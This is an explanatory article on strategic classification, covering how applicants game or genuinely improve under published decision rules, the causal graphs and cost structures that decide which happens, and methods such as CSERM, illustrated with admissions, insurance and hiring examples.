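# How people respond to published decision rules when several decision makers select from the same population

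## What happens when people know the rule that judges them?

Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning that studies predictions about people who have a stake in the result. Colleges, lenders and employers score applicants with rules learned from past records, and applicants who know such a rule change what they can to score better. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) gives examples: applicants retake the GRE or pay for a preparation course, borrowers open extra credit accounts before applying for a loan, and some students switch schools to raise their class rank.

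Such behaviour matters because a learned rule depends on old patterns continuing to hold. Students from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books ought to help a college predict who will succeed. But books are cheap, and Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, imagine parents who hear of the rule and buy an attic full of unread books. The number is then of very little use to the college. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

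### The game

The theory describes this as a game between a *decision maker*, the institution that publishes a rule and judges people with it, and *agents*, the people it judges. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, set out one round of it in roughly these steps:

1. The decision maker publishes a decision rule.
2. Agents read the rule and change their features (test scores, grades, account balances), at some cost to themselves.
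3. The decision maker applies the rule to the features as they now stand.
4. The true outcomes appear later: college results, loan repayments, accident claims.

The decision maker publishes its rule first and cannot change it afterward. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. Moving first gives the decision maker an advantage because it can predict how agents will react to each rule it might publish.

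Hardt and colleagues justify publishing the rule on the grounds that secrecy is a weak defence. Information leaks, outsiders can infer much from the decisions, and regulation sometimes requires openness. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) add in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* that a secret rule favours insiders who know how the system works.

In the original version, the decision is yes or no. Hardt and colleagues call the decision maker Jury and the agent Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which labels every possible set of features x as +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant may then change its features from x to y at a cost c(x, y), and its *best response* is the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so a rejected agent moves to the lowest-cost accepted position only if the move costs less than 2, and an agent who is already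 accepted stays put.

Suppose a college counts the books in applicants' homes, and the students who will do well are those whose homes start with more than 100. Each extra book costs 0.04. Buying 50 books then costs 2, so no family buys more than 49. If the college publishes the true threshold and admits everyone above 100, every home that starts with at least 52 books can reach 101 and get in. If it instead admits only those above 149, the homes that can afford to reach 150 are exactly those that started with 101 or more, so the college admits the right students. But a family that starts with 101 books, whose child already deserved a place, has to buy 49 more just to be admitted. Podimata's survey calls this kind of expense the *social burden* of a classifier.

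Hardt and colleagues prove that how far moving the threshold generalises as a solution depends on the costs. Call a cost *separable* if it is the price of the new position minus the value of the old one (or zero, if that difference is negative), as with books. For separable costs, they give an efficient algorithm that comes as close as one likes to the best accuracy any classifier could reach against agents who respond. For costs in general, even approximating that optimum is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. In a 2015 experiment on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their classifier beat a standard one even when the spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. However, the spammers' moves were simulated from a cost function, so the experiment tests the algorithm more than it shows how spammers behave.

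*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still starts from the Jury and Contestant definition, but the algorithms have been slow to reach practice. Levanon and Rosenfeld remarked in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) that hardly anyone was using them, and four years later Podimata was still looking for a concrete domain in which to deploy and test them.

### From moving a threshold to spending effort

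In the original game, Jury, the decision maker, tries to recover what was true of Contestant before Contestant changed any features. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, point out that this assumes changing the features leaves the true outcome unchanged. Under that assumption, every response is a deception, and the decision maker can only try to limit its effect.

Some responses to a rule improve the outcome it predicts, while others, such as buying books and leaving them unread, seem to change only the features it uses. Shavit and colleagues give the example of car insurers who charge less to drivers who have passed a driver's education course. New drivers sign up to get the discount, but if the course teaches them to drive more safely, they also have fewer accidents. The insurer's rule still predicts well, and the insurer pays out less. Kleinberg and Raghavan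 make a similar point about a classroom, where a student can raise a test mark by studying or cheating, and a homework mark by studying or looking up the answers online. The teacher sees only the marks and, like any decision maker who can't observe effort, can reward it only through the features it changes.

A model that leaves room for both kinds of response has to separate what agents do from what the decision maker sees. The version here follows Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, whose running example is college admissions. It has two equations:

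X = B + Ea

Y = X·θ* + O

X is the list of features the college sees, such as an SAT score and school grades. B is the *baseline*, the features the student would have without any strategic effort. The list a gives the effort the student puts into each activity, and the *effort conversion matrix* E turns that effort into features. Each column of E belongs to one activity and lists how much one unit of it changes each feature. One activity can change several features at once. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, buying a new car raises the car's safety rating by 2 and the cost of replacing it by 10,000, so the column for that activity is (2, 10000).

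Y is the true outcome, here the student's grade average at college. The *causal coefficients* θ* measure how much Y changes when each feature changes, and X·θ* is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient. O is everything else that affects college results, such as money worries or support at home.

The college does not know θ*. It publishes its own weights θ, the *decision rule*, and gives each student the score X·θ. Effort costs the student ½‖a‖², half the sum of the squared efforts, so each further unit of an activity costs more than the one before.

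The best response takes three lines of algebra. The student chooses a to maximise

(B + Ea)·θ − ½‖a‖².

The term B·θ does not depend on a and drops out of the choice. The term (Ea)·θ equals a·(Eᵀθ), where Eᵀ is E with its rows and columns swapped. What remains is a·(Eᵀθ) − ½‖a‖², whose slope with respect to a is Eᵀθ − a. The slope is zero at

a = Eᵀθ,

and because the cost curves upward this is the only maximum. In words, a student puts effort into each activity in proportion to the points that one unit of it earns under the published rule.

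Neither B nor O appears in the answer, so strong and weak students facing the same rule, with the same E, make the same effort. In the yes-or-no game, by contrast, only people within reach of the threshold move. Shavit and colleagues defend using a continuous score by arguing that many decisions, such as loan terms and insurance premiums, lie on a scale. Doubling all the weights doubles all the effort, so a decision maker could in theory produce any outcome by inflating its weights. Shavit and colleagues therefore cap the length of θ when they look for the rule with the best outcomes.

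All this assumes that agents know the rule, understand it and respond to it optimally. Harris and colleagues say this assumption needs checking in each setting. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) disputes it, citing recent evidence of substantial departures from it.

### Two rules for the same student

In their admissions simulation, Harris and colleagues set θ* = (0, 0.5), so SAT scores have no effect on college results and each extra point of school grades adds half a point to the college average. They concede that the zero may be contentious. It makes for a clear example, and the remaining numbers below are invented to go with it.

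In this example, SAT scores are measured in hundreds of points above 1000, so a student with an SAT of 1200 and school grades of 3.0 starts at B = (2, 3). This student has O = 1.2. The two activities are test preparation, which adds 100 SAT points per unit, and study, which adds one grade point per unit. Neither affects the other feature, so E is the identity matrix and the effort a equals θ. The college considers a mixed rule, θ = (0.4, 0.3), and a grades-only rule, θ = (0, 0.5). Both have length 0.5, so neither has the advantage of larger weights.

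| | Mixed rule (0.4, 0.3) | Grades-only rule (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on test preparation | 0.4 | 0 |
| Effort on study | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Cost of the effort | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| SAT | 1200 → 1240 | 1200 → 1200 |
| School grades | 3.0 → 3.3 | 3.0 → 3.5 |
| Score X·θ | 1.70 → 1.95 | 1.50 → 1.75 |
| College average Y | 2.70 → 2.85 | 2.70 → 2.95 |

The two rules are equally good for the student, since each adds 0.25 to the score for 0.125 of effort. But the college average rises by 0.25 under the grades-only rule and by only 0.15 under the mixed rule, because more than half of the effort under the mixed rule goes into the test, and that effort does not improve college results.

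The mixed rule's prediction also becomes wrong once the student responds to the rule. Harris and colleagues add a constant to the score to turn it into a predicted college average, and this constant doesn't affect effort. If the constant is chosen so that each rule is correct for this student at the start (1.0 for the mixed rule, 1.2 for the grades-only rule), both rules predict 2.95 after the student responds. The student reaches that average only under the grades-only rule.

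The comparison depends on E as well as on the weights. Suppose a unit of study also adds 50 SAT points. Under the mixed rule, study then adds 0.3 through grades and 0.2 through the SAT, so the student studies 0.5 units, as much as under the grades-only rule, and the college average rises by the same 0.25. The student also still does 0.4 units of test preparation, which does not raise the college average, and the total cost of effort rises to 0.205. So a weight on a feature that causes nothing can be harmful or merely wasteful, depending on which activities change that feature.

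### Why the college might choose the wrong weights

Even if the grades-only rule is better, a college might reasonably publish the mixed one because it found in its own records that students with high SAT scores do better. Explaining where that reasoning fails requires a few terms from the study of cause and effect.

A *causal graph* is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first helps to determine the second. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give an example from hiring. Software companies like applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. The arrow may run from contributions to skill, because contributing makes people better engineers, or from skill to contributions, because skilled engineers are the ones who contribute. The company's data may look the same in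 both cases. But if applicants start contributing more because the company counts it, their skill goes up only if contributing builds skill.

Those applicants perform an *intervention*, which means they set a variable by their own action, overriding whatever would normally have determined it. Everything the variable causes then changes with it, while its own causes stay the same. Miller and colleagues treat each agent's response to a rule as an intervention on that agent's features. This lets them formally distinguish *improvement*, a response that raises the true outcome, from *gaming*, which raises only the score.

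In the admissions model, arrows run from the published rule to effort, from effort and baseline to the features, and from the features to the college result. The student's family background, which the college cannot see, has one arrow to the baseline B and another to the college result O. A hidden common cause like this is called a *confounder*, and it opens a second route between the features and the result. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that statistical association travels along both the direct route and the one through the confounder, while the causal effect travels only along the direct route. Intervening on a feature closes the second route by cutting the arrow through which the confounder influences it.

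In a hypothetical group of students who all have school grades of 3.0, half come from well-off families, with SAT scores of 1300 and O = 1.6, and half come from poor families, with SAT scores of 1100 and O = 0.8. Since the SAT has no effect on college grades, their college averages are 3.1 and 2.3. A college that compares them finds a gap of 0.8 for 200 SAT points, or 0.4 for every hundred, which is the SAT weight in the mixed rule. That weight describes these students accurately. But if a student from a poor family prepares for the test and reaches 1300, the college predicts an average of 3.1 and the student gets 2.3, because test preparation has not changed anything at home.

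The standard tool for finding weights is *ordinary least squares* regression, which picks the weights that minimise the squared errors of prediction on past data. Harris and colleagues show in one line where it goes wrong. Substituting the true equation for Y into the formula for the estimate gives

estimate = θ* + (ΣXXᵀ)⁻¹ ΣXO,

where the sums run over all past students. If features and O were unrelated (and O averaged zero, or the college fitted a constant), the second term would shrink towards zero as the records grew. Family background ties them together, so it does not shrink, and collecting more students only makes the college surer of a wrong number. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives the two conditions for it: the missing variable helps to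 predict the outcome, and it is correlated with the variables that the analyst did include. Family background meets both.

Harris and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 on partly synthetic data. Starting from the records of 1,000 real students, they generated applicants from advantaged and disadvantaged backgrounds and set the true effect of SAT scores on college grades to zero. Over 5,000 rounds, ordinary least squares kept estimating that 100 more SAT points raise the college grade average by 0.05. The experiment is good evidence about the method, but because the zero effect was an assumption, it provides no evidence about the real SAT. Harris and colleagues removed the bias by using the published rules as an *instrument*, a variable that moves the features, affects the outcome only through them and is independent of the confounders.

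A biased weight does little harm as long as people don't change their behavior in response to it. An SAT score that reflects family background still helps predict who will do well, so it can be useful to a college that only wants a forecast. Horowitz and Rosenfeld call this kind of feature *correlative* because it predicts the outcome without causing it. Publishing the rule creates a problem because students can then raise their SAT scores without changing their family background. Shavit and colleagues describe this result as backfiring, since the students' response breaks the correlation that justified the feature's weight.

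### Selection and competition

So far the college has scored every applicant and later learned how each fared. Real colleges turn people away and never find out how those people would have done. Vo, Aadil and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection*, add this *selection* step to the linear model. The published weights now affect both how applicants prepare and whose results the college sees, since it has results only for the students its own rule selected. The college also now aims for good results among the students it enrols rather than among all applicants.

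Applicants also usually face more than one institution. Vo and colleagues consider a statistics department and a cyber-security department that select from the same students, each with its own published rule and its own causal coefficients. A student shows both departments the same SAT score and grades, so preparing for one changes what the other sees. A student admitted by both can enrol in only one, so each department's records depend partly on the other's decisions.

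## When does a response improve the outcome, and when only the score?

Before a department worries about its rivals, it has to know what its own rule does to the students who respond to it. It can see their scores go up. Whether they will also do better at college depends on how the same students would have done without the rule, and Miller and colleagues define improvement by that comparison. For a rule f,

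I(f) = average outcome after people respond to f − average outcome before they respond.

If I(f) is above zero, the rule incentivizes improvement. Otherwise, in their terms, it incentivizes gaming.

The first average is a *counterfactual*, the average outcome that people with these original features would have had if they had changed them. To compute it, we first use a person's original features to infer what we can about the unobserved factors. We then set the features the person chose to change to their new values and update everything those features affect. Finally, we compute the outcome, keeping the unobserved factors unchanged.

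By this definition, the student from a poor family who reached an SAT score of 1300 through test preparation adds nothing to I(f), because O stays the same.

In the linear model, the features move by Ea while B and O stay fixed, so I(f) = (Ea)·θ*. This is 0.25 for the grades-only rule and 0.15 for the mixed rule, so both count as incentivizing improvement, even though the mixed rule encourages test preparation. I(f) is a net figure for a whole population and can be positive even if some people end up worse off, so Miller and colleagues also define it for people with given features. It also leaves out the burden of the effort. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) object that the definition doesn't make clear whether the improvement benefits the agents or the institution.

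### Two explanations for the same records

In the hiring example, open-source contributions may cause skill or only reflect it, and I(f) can differ greatly between the two cases. Suppose that contributions and skill each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. The records would follow this distribution whether skill equals half of contributions plus other influences or contributions equal half of skill plus other influences. But if every applicant raises contributions by 1, average skill rises by 0.5 in the first case and doesn't change in the second.

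In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) assume that the observed relation between features and outcomes stays the same after people respond, so an applicant who moves to new features has the same chance of success as the people who already had them. The decision maker then doesn't have to sort features into causal and non-causal, which helps when they lack the knowledge to do so. But a company using this method would predict a gain of 0.5 in both cases. Shrivastava and colleagues find the approach best justified where features are real skills or credentials rather than signals of them, and deciding whether they are requires a causal judgement.

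*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of feature in one causal graph of hiring. A master's degree in software engineering makes an applicant more qualified, while activity on the code-sharing site GitHub is a result of being qualified. The paper is about *recourse*, the advice that rejected applicants get about what to change. An applicant told to be more active on GitHub can use a tool that generates commits (recorded code changes) every day. If many do, activity will no longer indicate ability, and the company's next model will give it less weight and may reject applicants who took the advice. A degree is a safer recommendation because it still makes applicants more qualified when many of them get one.

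### Why costs matter too

A decision maker cannot avoid gaming just by checking that its rule uses only causal features, because people may respond by changing features that the rule never mentions. Miller and colleagues give a small example with two features, which we can call training and open-source work. Skill is training plus chance, and open-source work is skill plus chance, so training causes skill and open-source work only reflects it. The company scores applicants on open-source work alone, one point per unit.

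An applicant who changes the two features by d₁ and d₂ pays

½(C₁₁d₁² + 2C₁₂d₁d₂ + C₂₂d₂²).

C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure the cost of each change by itself, and C₁₂ measures how the two interact. Making both changes together costs less than the sum of their separate costs if C₁₂ is negative, and more if it is positive. Miller and colleagues fix the scale by requiring C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1.

The score rises by d₂, so the applicant maximizes d₂ minus the cost. Setting both slopes to zero gives

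C₁₁d₁ + C₁₂d₂ = 0 and C₁₂d₁ + C₂₂d₂ = 1,

and the solution is d₁ = −C₁₂, d₂ = C₁₁. Skill changes only through training, one for one, so I(f) = −C₁₂.

| C₁₁, C₂₂, C₁₂ | Training | Open-source work | Skill, I(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25, 1, −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.25 | +0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1.25, 1, +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.25 | −0.5 |

The causal graph and the rule are the same in all three rows. In the first row, perhaps applicants take a course whose exercises are open-source projects, and the company gets applicants with more skill by rewarding something that does not cause skill. In the last row, both activities take up the same evenings, so applicants train less in order to contribute more. Whether a rule leads to improvement therefore depends on the costs as well as the graph.

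The costs in the first row are those of the college applicant for whom a unit of study adds 50 SAT points as well as a grade point, so the row is less unusual than it may look. If the college counted only the SAT, with a weight of 1, this student would do one unit of test preparation and half a unit of study. The student's college average would rise by 0.25, although the SAT itself has no effect on it.

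Kleinberg and Raghavan reach a similar conclusion in their classroom example. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. A student who cares about only one of the marks gains most by cheating or copying. But if the teacher weights the two equally, an hour of studying earns 4 marks and an hour of cheating or copying earns 3, so a student with a fixed number of hours spends them all studying.

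If studying added only 1 mark to each, no weights would get the student to study. The student could replace an hour of study with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 20 minutes left over. A more complicated grading scheme wouldn't help either, as long as higher marks never lower the grade. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any such scheme can induce a given division of effort, a weighted sum can too.

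*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) states that improvement is possible only if some way of improving raises the score more per unit of effort than every way of gaming. This condition fits cases where each further hour takes the same effort. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) shows that in such cases an agent needs to change only one feature, the one that contributes most to the score per unit of effort. When each further hour takes more effort than the last, as in the admissions model, agents spread their hours over everything that raises their score, and some gaming usually accompanies the improvement.

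Efthymiou and colleagues also doubt that two categories are enough. Diet and cholesterol both affect the risk of heart disease, so a patient who lowers cholesterol with statins has improved by any causal definition. A doctor may still prefer that the patient eat better, since the drugs can have side effects. Miller and colleagues similarly concede that people usually use "gaming" as a moral term and usually judge from the point of view of whoever runs the system.

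### Designing good incentives means solving a causal problem

If both the causal graph and the costs matter, a decision maker who knows the costs still has to find out the graph. Miller and colleagues formalize this using a hypothetical procedure that takes past data and a cost function, and either returns a rule with I(f) above zero or correctly reports that none exists. They prove that anyone who had such a procedure could use it to work out the direction of every arrow in a causal graph.

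The starting point is a graph whose connections are known but whose arrowheads are missing. For a connection between two variables V and W:

1. Treat W as the outcome and all the other variables as features.
2. Add a copy of V, which keeps a record of its original value.
3. Make changes to V free, and make changes to anything else (the copy included) cost more than any rule could be worth.
4. Ask the procedure for a rule that raises the average of W.

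Suppose the causal arrow runs from V to W. Miller and colleagues assume that some change to V, chosen for each agent based on the agent's features, then raises the average of W. The rule can give a point to agents who set V to the value this change requires. It computes that value from the copy, which stays fixed when agents change V. Since the change is free, agents make it, so a good rule exists and the procedure must return one.

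If the arrow instead runs from W to V, changing V cannot affect W, because a path from V back to W would create a loop and the graph has none. The procedure then has to report failure. Its result therefore shows the arrow's direction in either case, so calling it once for each connection gives the direction of every arrow in the graph.

A similar argument applies to a simplification in several earlier papers, which assume a cost function that increases with how much an action raises the true outcome and is zero for all other actions. Anyone who could write down such a function would already know which features cause the outcome. In a linear model, they could identify the causes by evaluating the function for raising and lowering each feature by one unit. If both values are zero, the feature does not cause the outcome.

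The theorem is about a procedure that works for every outcome and every cost function, so a college that happens to find one good rule has not worked out the whole graph. The assumption about V fails if V changes the spread of W but not its average, because then there is nothing to incentivize even though an arrow runs from V to W. Miller and colleagues prove that the assumption holds for a broad class of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, as long as no effects cancel out exactly.

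The result is discouraging because past data often cannot show which variables cause which. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives an example with three variables, X, Y and W. If the relations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, the same data fit a chain from X through Y to W, the reverse chain, and a graph in which Y causes both X and W. Raising X raises W only in the first of these, and more such data would not help to determine which of the three is correct.

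But this is close to a worst case. Ni's review describes several properties that can reveal causal direction without an experiment, including non-Gaussian noise, nonlinear relations and equal noise variances. Many models in the class that Miller and colleagues consider have one of these properties. They say that their results are "not hardness results per se", since the only obstacles are the usual limits of causal inference. Hidden common causes, which their theorem leaves out but the admissions model includes, make causal direction harder to identify.

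Later work mostly gets around the theorem by dropping the assumption that the decision maker has only observational data. Shavit and colleagues point out that a decision maker can publish different rules and watch how people respond, which amounts to running experiments.

### Three aims that call for different rules

A decision maker who knew every causal effect would still have to choose what the rule should achieve. Shavit and colleagues separate three aims: the best outcomes for agents, the most accurate predictions, and weights equal to the true causal coefficients. They use a car insurance example to show that these aims can conflict when a cause is hidden.

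The insurer sees whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan and has a motorcycle licence. It does not see how defensively the customer drives. Let Y be the reduction in expected accident costs, so that higher is better. In that order the causal coefficients are θ* = (0, 0, 1, 1), which means that only the licence and defensive driving affect accidents directly. Customers can do two things:

- Buying a new car has the column (1, 0, 0, 2) in E. The customer owns a car and drives more defensively to protect it.
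- Learning to ride a motorcycle has the column (0, 0, 1, −2). The customer gets a licence and some understanding of motorcyclists, but also a taste for thrills.

One unit of buying a car changes the outcome by 2, and one unit of learning to ride changes it by 1 − 2 = −1. Since effort equals Eᵀθ, the effect of rewarding each visible feature with a weight of 1 can be calculated from these values.

| Feature rewarded | Response | Change in score | Change in outcome |
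|---|---|---|---|
| Car ownership | Buy a car | +1 | +2 |
| Minivan | None | 0 | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | Learn to ride | +1 | −1 |

An insurer that wants fewer accidents should reward car ownership, even though ownership has a causal coefficient of zero. With the length of θ capped at 1, the exact optimum is proportional to (2, 0, −1), which also puts a negative weight on the licence, and it raises the outcome by about 2.24. However, this optimum requires customers to put negative effort into motorcycling. If nobody can unlearn how to ride, the insurer does best by rewarding ownership alone.

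An insurer that wants accurate prices should give some weight to minivans. Minivan drivers in this example are often parents who drive carefully, so driving a minivan provides information about the hidden feature. Neither action changes whether a customer drives a minivan, so that information remains accurate after customers respond. If customers could buy a minivan just for the discount, they would be no safer, and the feature would become less useful. Rewarding car ownership, in contrast, makes predictions worse. When a customer buys a car, the score goes up by 1 and the outcome by 2, while customers who already owned a car get a better score without any change in their driving.

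The correct coefficients for the visible features are (0, 0, 1), with all the weight on the licence. An insurer that published them would still cause more accidents, because what people do to get a licence has a side effect that the insurer can't see.

If every feature were visible, publishing θ* would satisfy the aims for accuracy and the coefficients, but not generally the aim for outcomes. Shavit and colleagues say it would satisfy all three. θ* does give the best outcome if the decision maker subtracts the agents' costs from the benefit, because agents facing θ* weigh the true benefit of each action against its cost. But Shavit and colleagues cap the length of θ instead, and under a cap their formula makes the best rule proportional to EEᵀθ*. For the college where a unit of study adds 50 SAT points, that rule puts half as much weight on the SAT as on grades. It raises the college average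 by 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the grades-only rule at the same length of 0.5. The college gains by counting the SAT, even though the test has no effect on results, because students also study to do well on it.

### When people change the outcome and the features follow

In the cases so far, agents change their features, which may or may not change the outcome. Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024), in *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, study agents who can change only the outcome, which their features then reflect. Suppose skill causes GitHub activity. Rewarding that activity leads to gaming if applicants can generate commits with a tool, but to improvement if they can look more active only by becoming better engineers.

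Their main example is a labour-market model that the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury published in 1993. Workers are skilled or unskilled, and becoming skilled costs some of them more than others. The employer sees only a noisy test result and hires everyone above a threshold. A worker trains if

wage × (chance of passing if skilled − chance of passing if unskilled)

is more than the cost of training. Say the wage is 10 and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. If 80% of skilled workers and 30% of unskilled workers pass, training is worth 5, and half of the workers train. If the employer lowers the threshold until 95% and 75% pass, it is worth only 2, and a fifth of them do. No one can game this test, but the rule still decides how much improvement there is.

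Somerstep and colleagues compare an employer that anticipates how workers will respond to its hiring threshold with one that only reacts. The reactive employer sets the best threshold for the current workforce and repeats until nothing changes. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions on wages and profits, more workers become skilled under the anticipating employer, which also earns at least as much. In the extreme case where hiring an unskilled worker costs nothing, the reactive employer hires everyone, so no one has a reason to train.

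They also prove that a reactive employer can settle into treating two groups of workers differently even if the groups are identical in ability and costs, with one group mostly skilled and the other mostly not. An anticipating employer with a good enough test keeps the gap small, since it profits from having both groups train.

In 2024, Somerstep and colleagues simulated a more detailed market, where skill varies continuously and the groups affect each other, and found only some of these benefits. The anticipating employer still usually had more skilled workers. But the workers' total welfare was lower than under the reactive employer, and the advantage in fairness disappeared.

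Góis and colleagues have since found a similar loss in the more usual setting, where features cause outcomes. When an institution begins to anticipate responses, agents are worse off in the short term because fewer feature profiles are accepted. They then account for long-term harm to people whom the institution accepts wrongly, such as a borrower who gets a home loan and later loses the house. If that harm is large enough, agents can gain overall from a stricter rule, because some who would have gamed the old rule improve instead.

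## Should a rule rely only on features that cause the outcome?

A college might drop the SAT and score applicants only on features that cause college success, because students can raise an SAT score without becoming better students. Such a rule may not lead to the best outcomes, since in the insurance example the feature most worth rewarding, car ownership, had a causal coefficient of zero. People also defend causal rules because they expect them to stay accurate, to be better for the people being scored, or to be fairer. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

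### What a response does to the data

Horowitz and Rosenfeld look only at accuracy. When people respond to a rule, they always change who has which features. They may also change how often people with given features have a good outcome. Responses to correlative features generally change both. If a rule uses only causal features, and these are independent of the hidden causes of the outcome, responses change only who has which features, which statisticians call *covariate shift*.

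Suppose that 100 of 200 students have a high value on some feature, and 80% of them succeed at college. The other 100 have a low value, and 30% of them succeed. The college then publishes a rule that rewards a high value, and 50 of the students with a low value raise theirs.

| Feature in the rule | High students who succeed, before | Movers who succeed | High students who succeed, after |
|---|---|---|---|
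| SAT, with no effect on college results | 80 of 100 (80%) | 15 of 50 | 95 of 150 (63%) |
| Grades, unrelated to support at home | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 50 | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| Grades, higher where there is more support | 80 of 100 (80%) | 30 of 50 | 110 of 150 (73%) |

Students who raise their SAT scores still have a 30% chance of success, so the success rate among high scorers falls. Grades, unlike SAT scores, affect college results. If students with low grades have as much support at home as other students, those who raise their grades succeed as often as anyone else with high grades, and the success rate among students with high grades stays the same. But if they have less support, better grades only partly make up for it (the table assumes that 60% of them succeed), and that rate falls.

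The admissions model belongs in the last row because family background affects both the baseline and the college result. So a college that drops the SAT and runs an ordinary regression on grades would still overestimate the effect of a better grade on that result.

For the general case, Horowitz and Rosenfeld derive a ratio that measures the departure from covariate shift. For a hidden factor u and final features x′, it equals

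ν = (share of people with u who end up at x′) / (share of all people who end up at x′).

If ν is close to 1 for every u, the final features reveal almost nothing about the hidden factor and keep roughly their old meaning.

The college also needs different data for the two kinds of change. Once the 50 students have raised their SAT scores, the college cannot tell them from the original 100, and more records of the same kind will not help. However, if it knows how students respond, it can work out the most accurate rule based on the SAT using only its records from before the rule. With grades, students may move to combinations of features that were rare before, so new records do help.

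### Training on both kinds of feature

Horowitz and Rosenfeld's own method, CSERM, keeps the correlative features but treats them differently from the causal ones. Someone has to tell it which are which. It then works in rounds:

1. Estimate how the outcome depends on all the features, starting with data from before anyone responded. The correlative features stand in for the hidden causes.
2. For a candidate rule, predict how each person would respond, and estimate the new outcome from the person's new causal features and *old* correlative ones. A student who prepares for the SAT still has the same home.
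3. Choose the rule whose decisions best match these new outcomes.
4. Publish it, observe the responses and outcomes, and repeat with the larger dataset.

The later data record correlative features only after people have changed them, so CSERM uses a model of the early data to estimate their original values. An optional term favours rules that draw people towards rare combinations of features, so that the institution learns what outcomes people with those combinations have.

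In 2023, Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested the method for ten rounds on two public datasets, one on card fraud and one on spam. They used real features but simulated the responses and built the functions that determined the outcomes.

| Training method | Accuracy, card fraud | Accuracy, spam | Agents' welfare, card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.7% | 75.4% | 0.25 |
| Strategy-aware, outcomes assumed fixed | 78.4% | 84.0% | −0.16 |
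| CSERM | 86.6% | 92.4% | −0.48 |

On card fraud, CSERM gained accuracy largely by getting people to improve. It moved 11.8% of cases from a bad outcome to a good one, against 1.6% for strategy-aware training. But the agents' welfare, meaning the average value of the decisions they received minus the effort they put in, fell well below zero. This measure leaves out any benefit people get from the better outcomes themselves, so it may overstate their loss. Still, a rule can be accurate and produce improvement while people put in more effort than the decisions are worth to them.

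In the spam experiment, one causal feature improved the outcome within the range of the original data but harmed it beyond that range. Strategy-aware training moved 7.2% of cases from a good outcome to a bad one, compared with 0.1% for CSERM. The estimated accuracy of strategy-aware training was still 91.2%, so the estimate didn't reveal the problem.

These experiments give little support to dropping correlative features. Horowitz and Rosenfeld also retrained a rule on the causal features alone, and it improved much less over the rounds than CSERM did. In one of their synthetic examples, the best rule uses only the correlative feature, because people who respond to the causal one change it too much and turn good outcomes into bad ones.

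CSERM also doesn't seem to need every label to be right. Accuracy declined slowly as more randomly chosen features were mislabelled, with causal features marked as correlative and vice versa. With every feature mislabelled, CSERM did about as well as strategy-aware training on card fraud and still did better on spam. Discarding the same features instead made accuracy fall quickly and sharply. This suggests that an institution unsure whether a feature is causal should keep it, but two datasets with constructed outcomes are weak evidence.

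### When a causal rule makes no mistakes

Góis and colleagues have since made a stronger case for causal rules. They argue that an institution does not need to know the hidden factor if it can get people to move to where that factor no longer matters.

In the paper's worked example, agents have a causal feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and half of them also have a hidden advantage worth 0.5. The outcome is good if x plus any advantage is at least 0, so it is always bad when x is below −0.5 and always good when x is 0 or more. For values in between, the outcome depends on the hidden advantage, and a correlative feature would help the institution guess who has it.

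Suppose the institution instead accepts everyone with x of at least 0, without guessing. An agent gains 0.5 from being accepted and loses an amount equal to the distance it moves. Everyone between −0.5 and 0 then moves up to 0, where the outcome is good with or without the advantage. Everyone below −0.5 would lose more by moving than they would gain, so they stay put and have a bad outcome. The rule therefore makes no errors. It also makes none if acceptance is worth more than 0.5, because the additional people who move up to 0 have good outcomes too.

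Góis and colleagues prove that such an error-free causal rule exists under these conditions:

- The causal features and the hidden factor together settle the outcome, with no further element of chance.
- Changing a causal feature in the favourable direction never makes the outcome worse, and the underlying score changes without jumps.
- A change of limited size is enough to take anyone out of the ambiguous region, and acceptance is worth at least the cost of that change.

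The spam trap violates the second condition. The third is also demanding, since it requires, for example, that a high enough income guarantee repayment whatever the borrower's other circumstances. But the causal rule can be best even where the theorem doesn't apply. In the worked example, it remains the most accurate linear rule until the value of acceptance falls to about a third. Below that, at least down to 0.2, a rule that also uses the correlative feature is more accurate.

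### When chance plays a part

If the outcome is partly random and the hidden factor matters everywhere, no rule can avoid errors. Góis and colleagues then consider an institution that has only data from before people respond. They measure its loss by cross-entropy, which penalizes predicted probabilities more heavily the more confidently wrong they are, and split it into three parts:

loss = missing information + transfer error + randomness.

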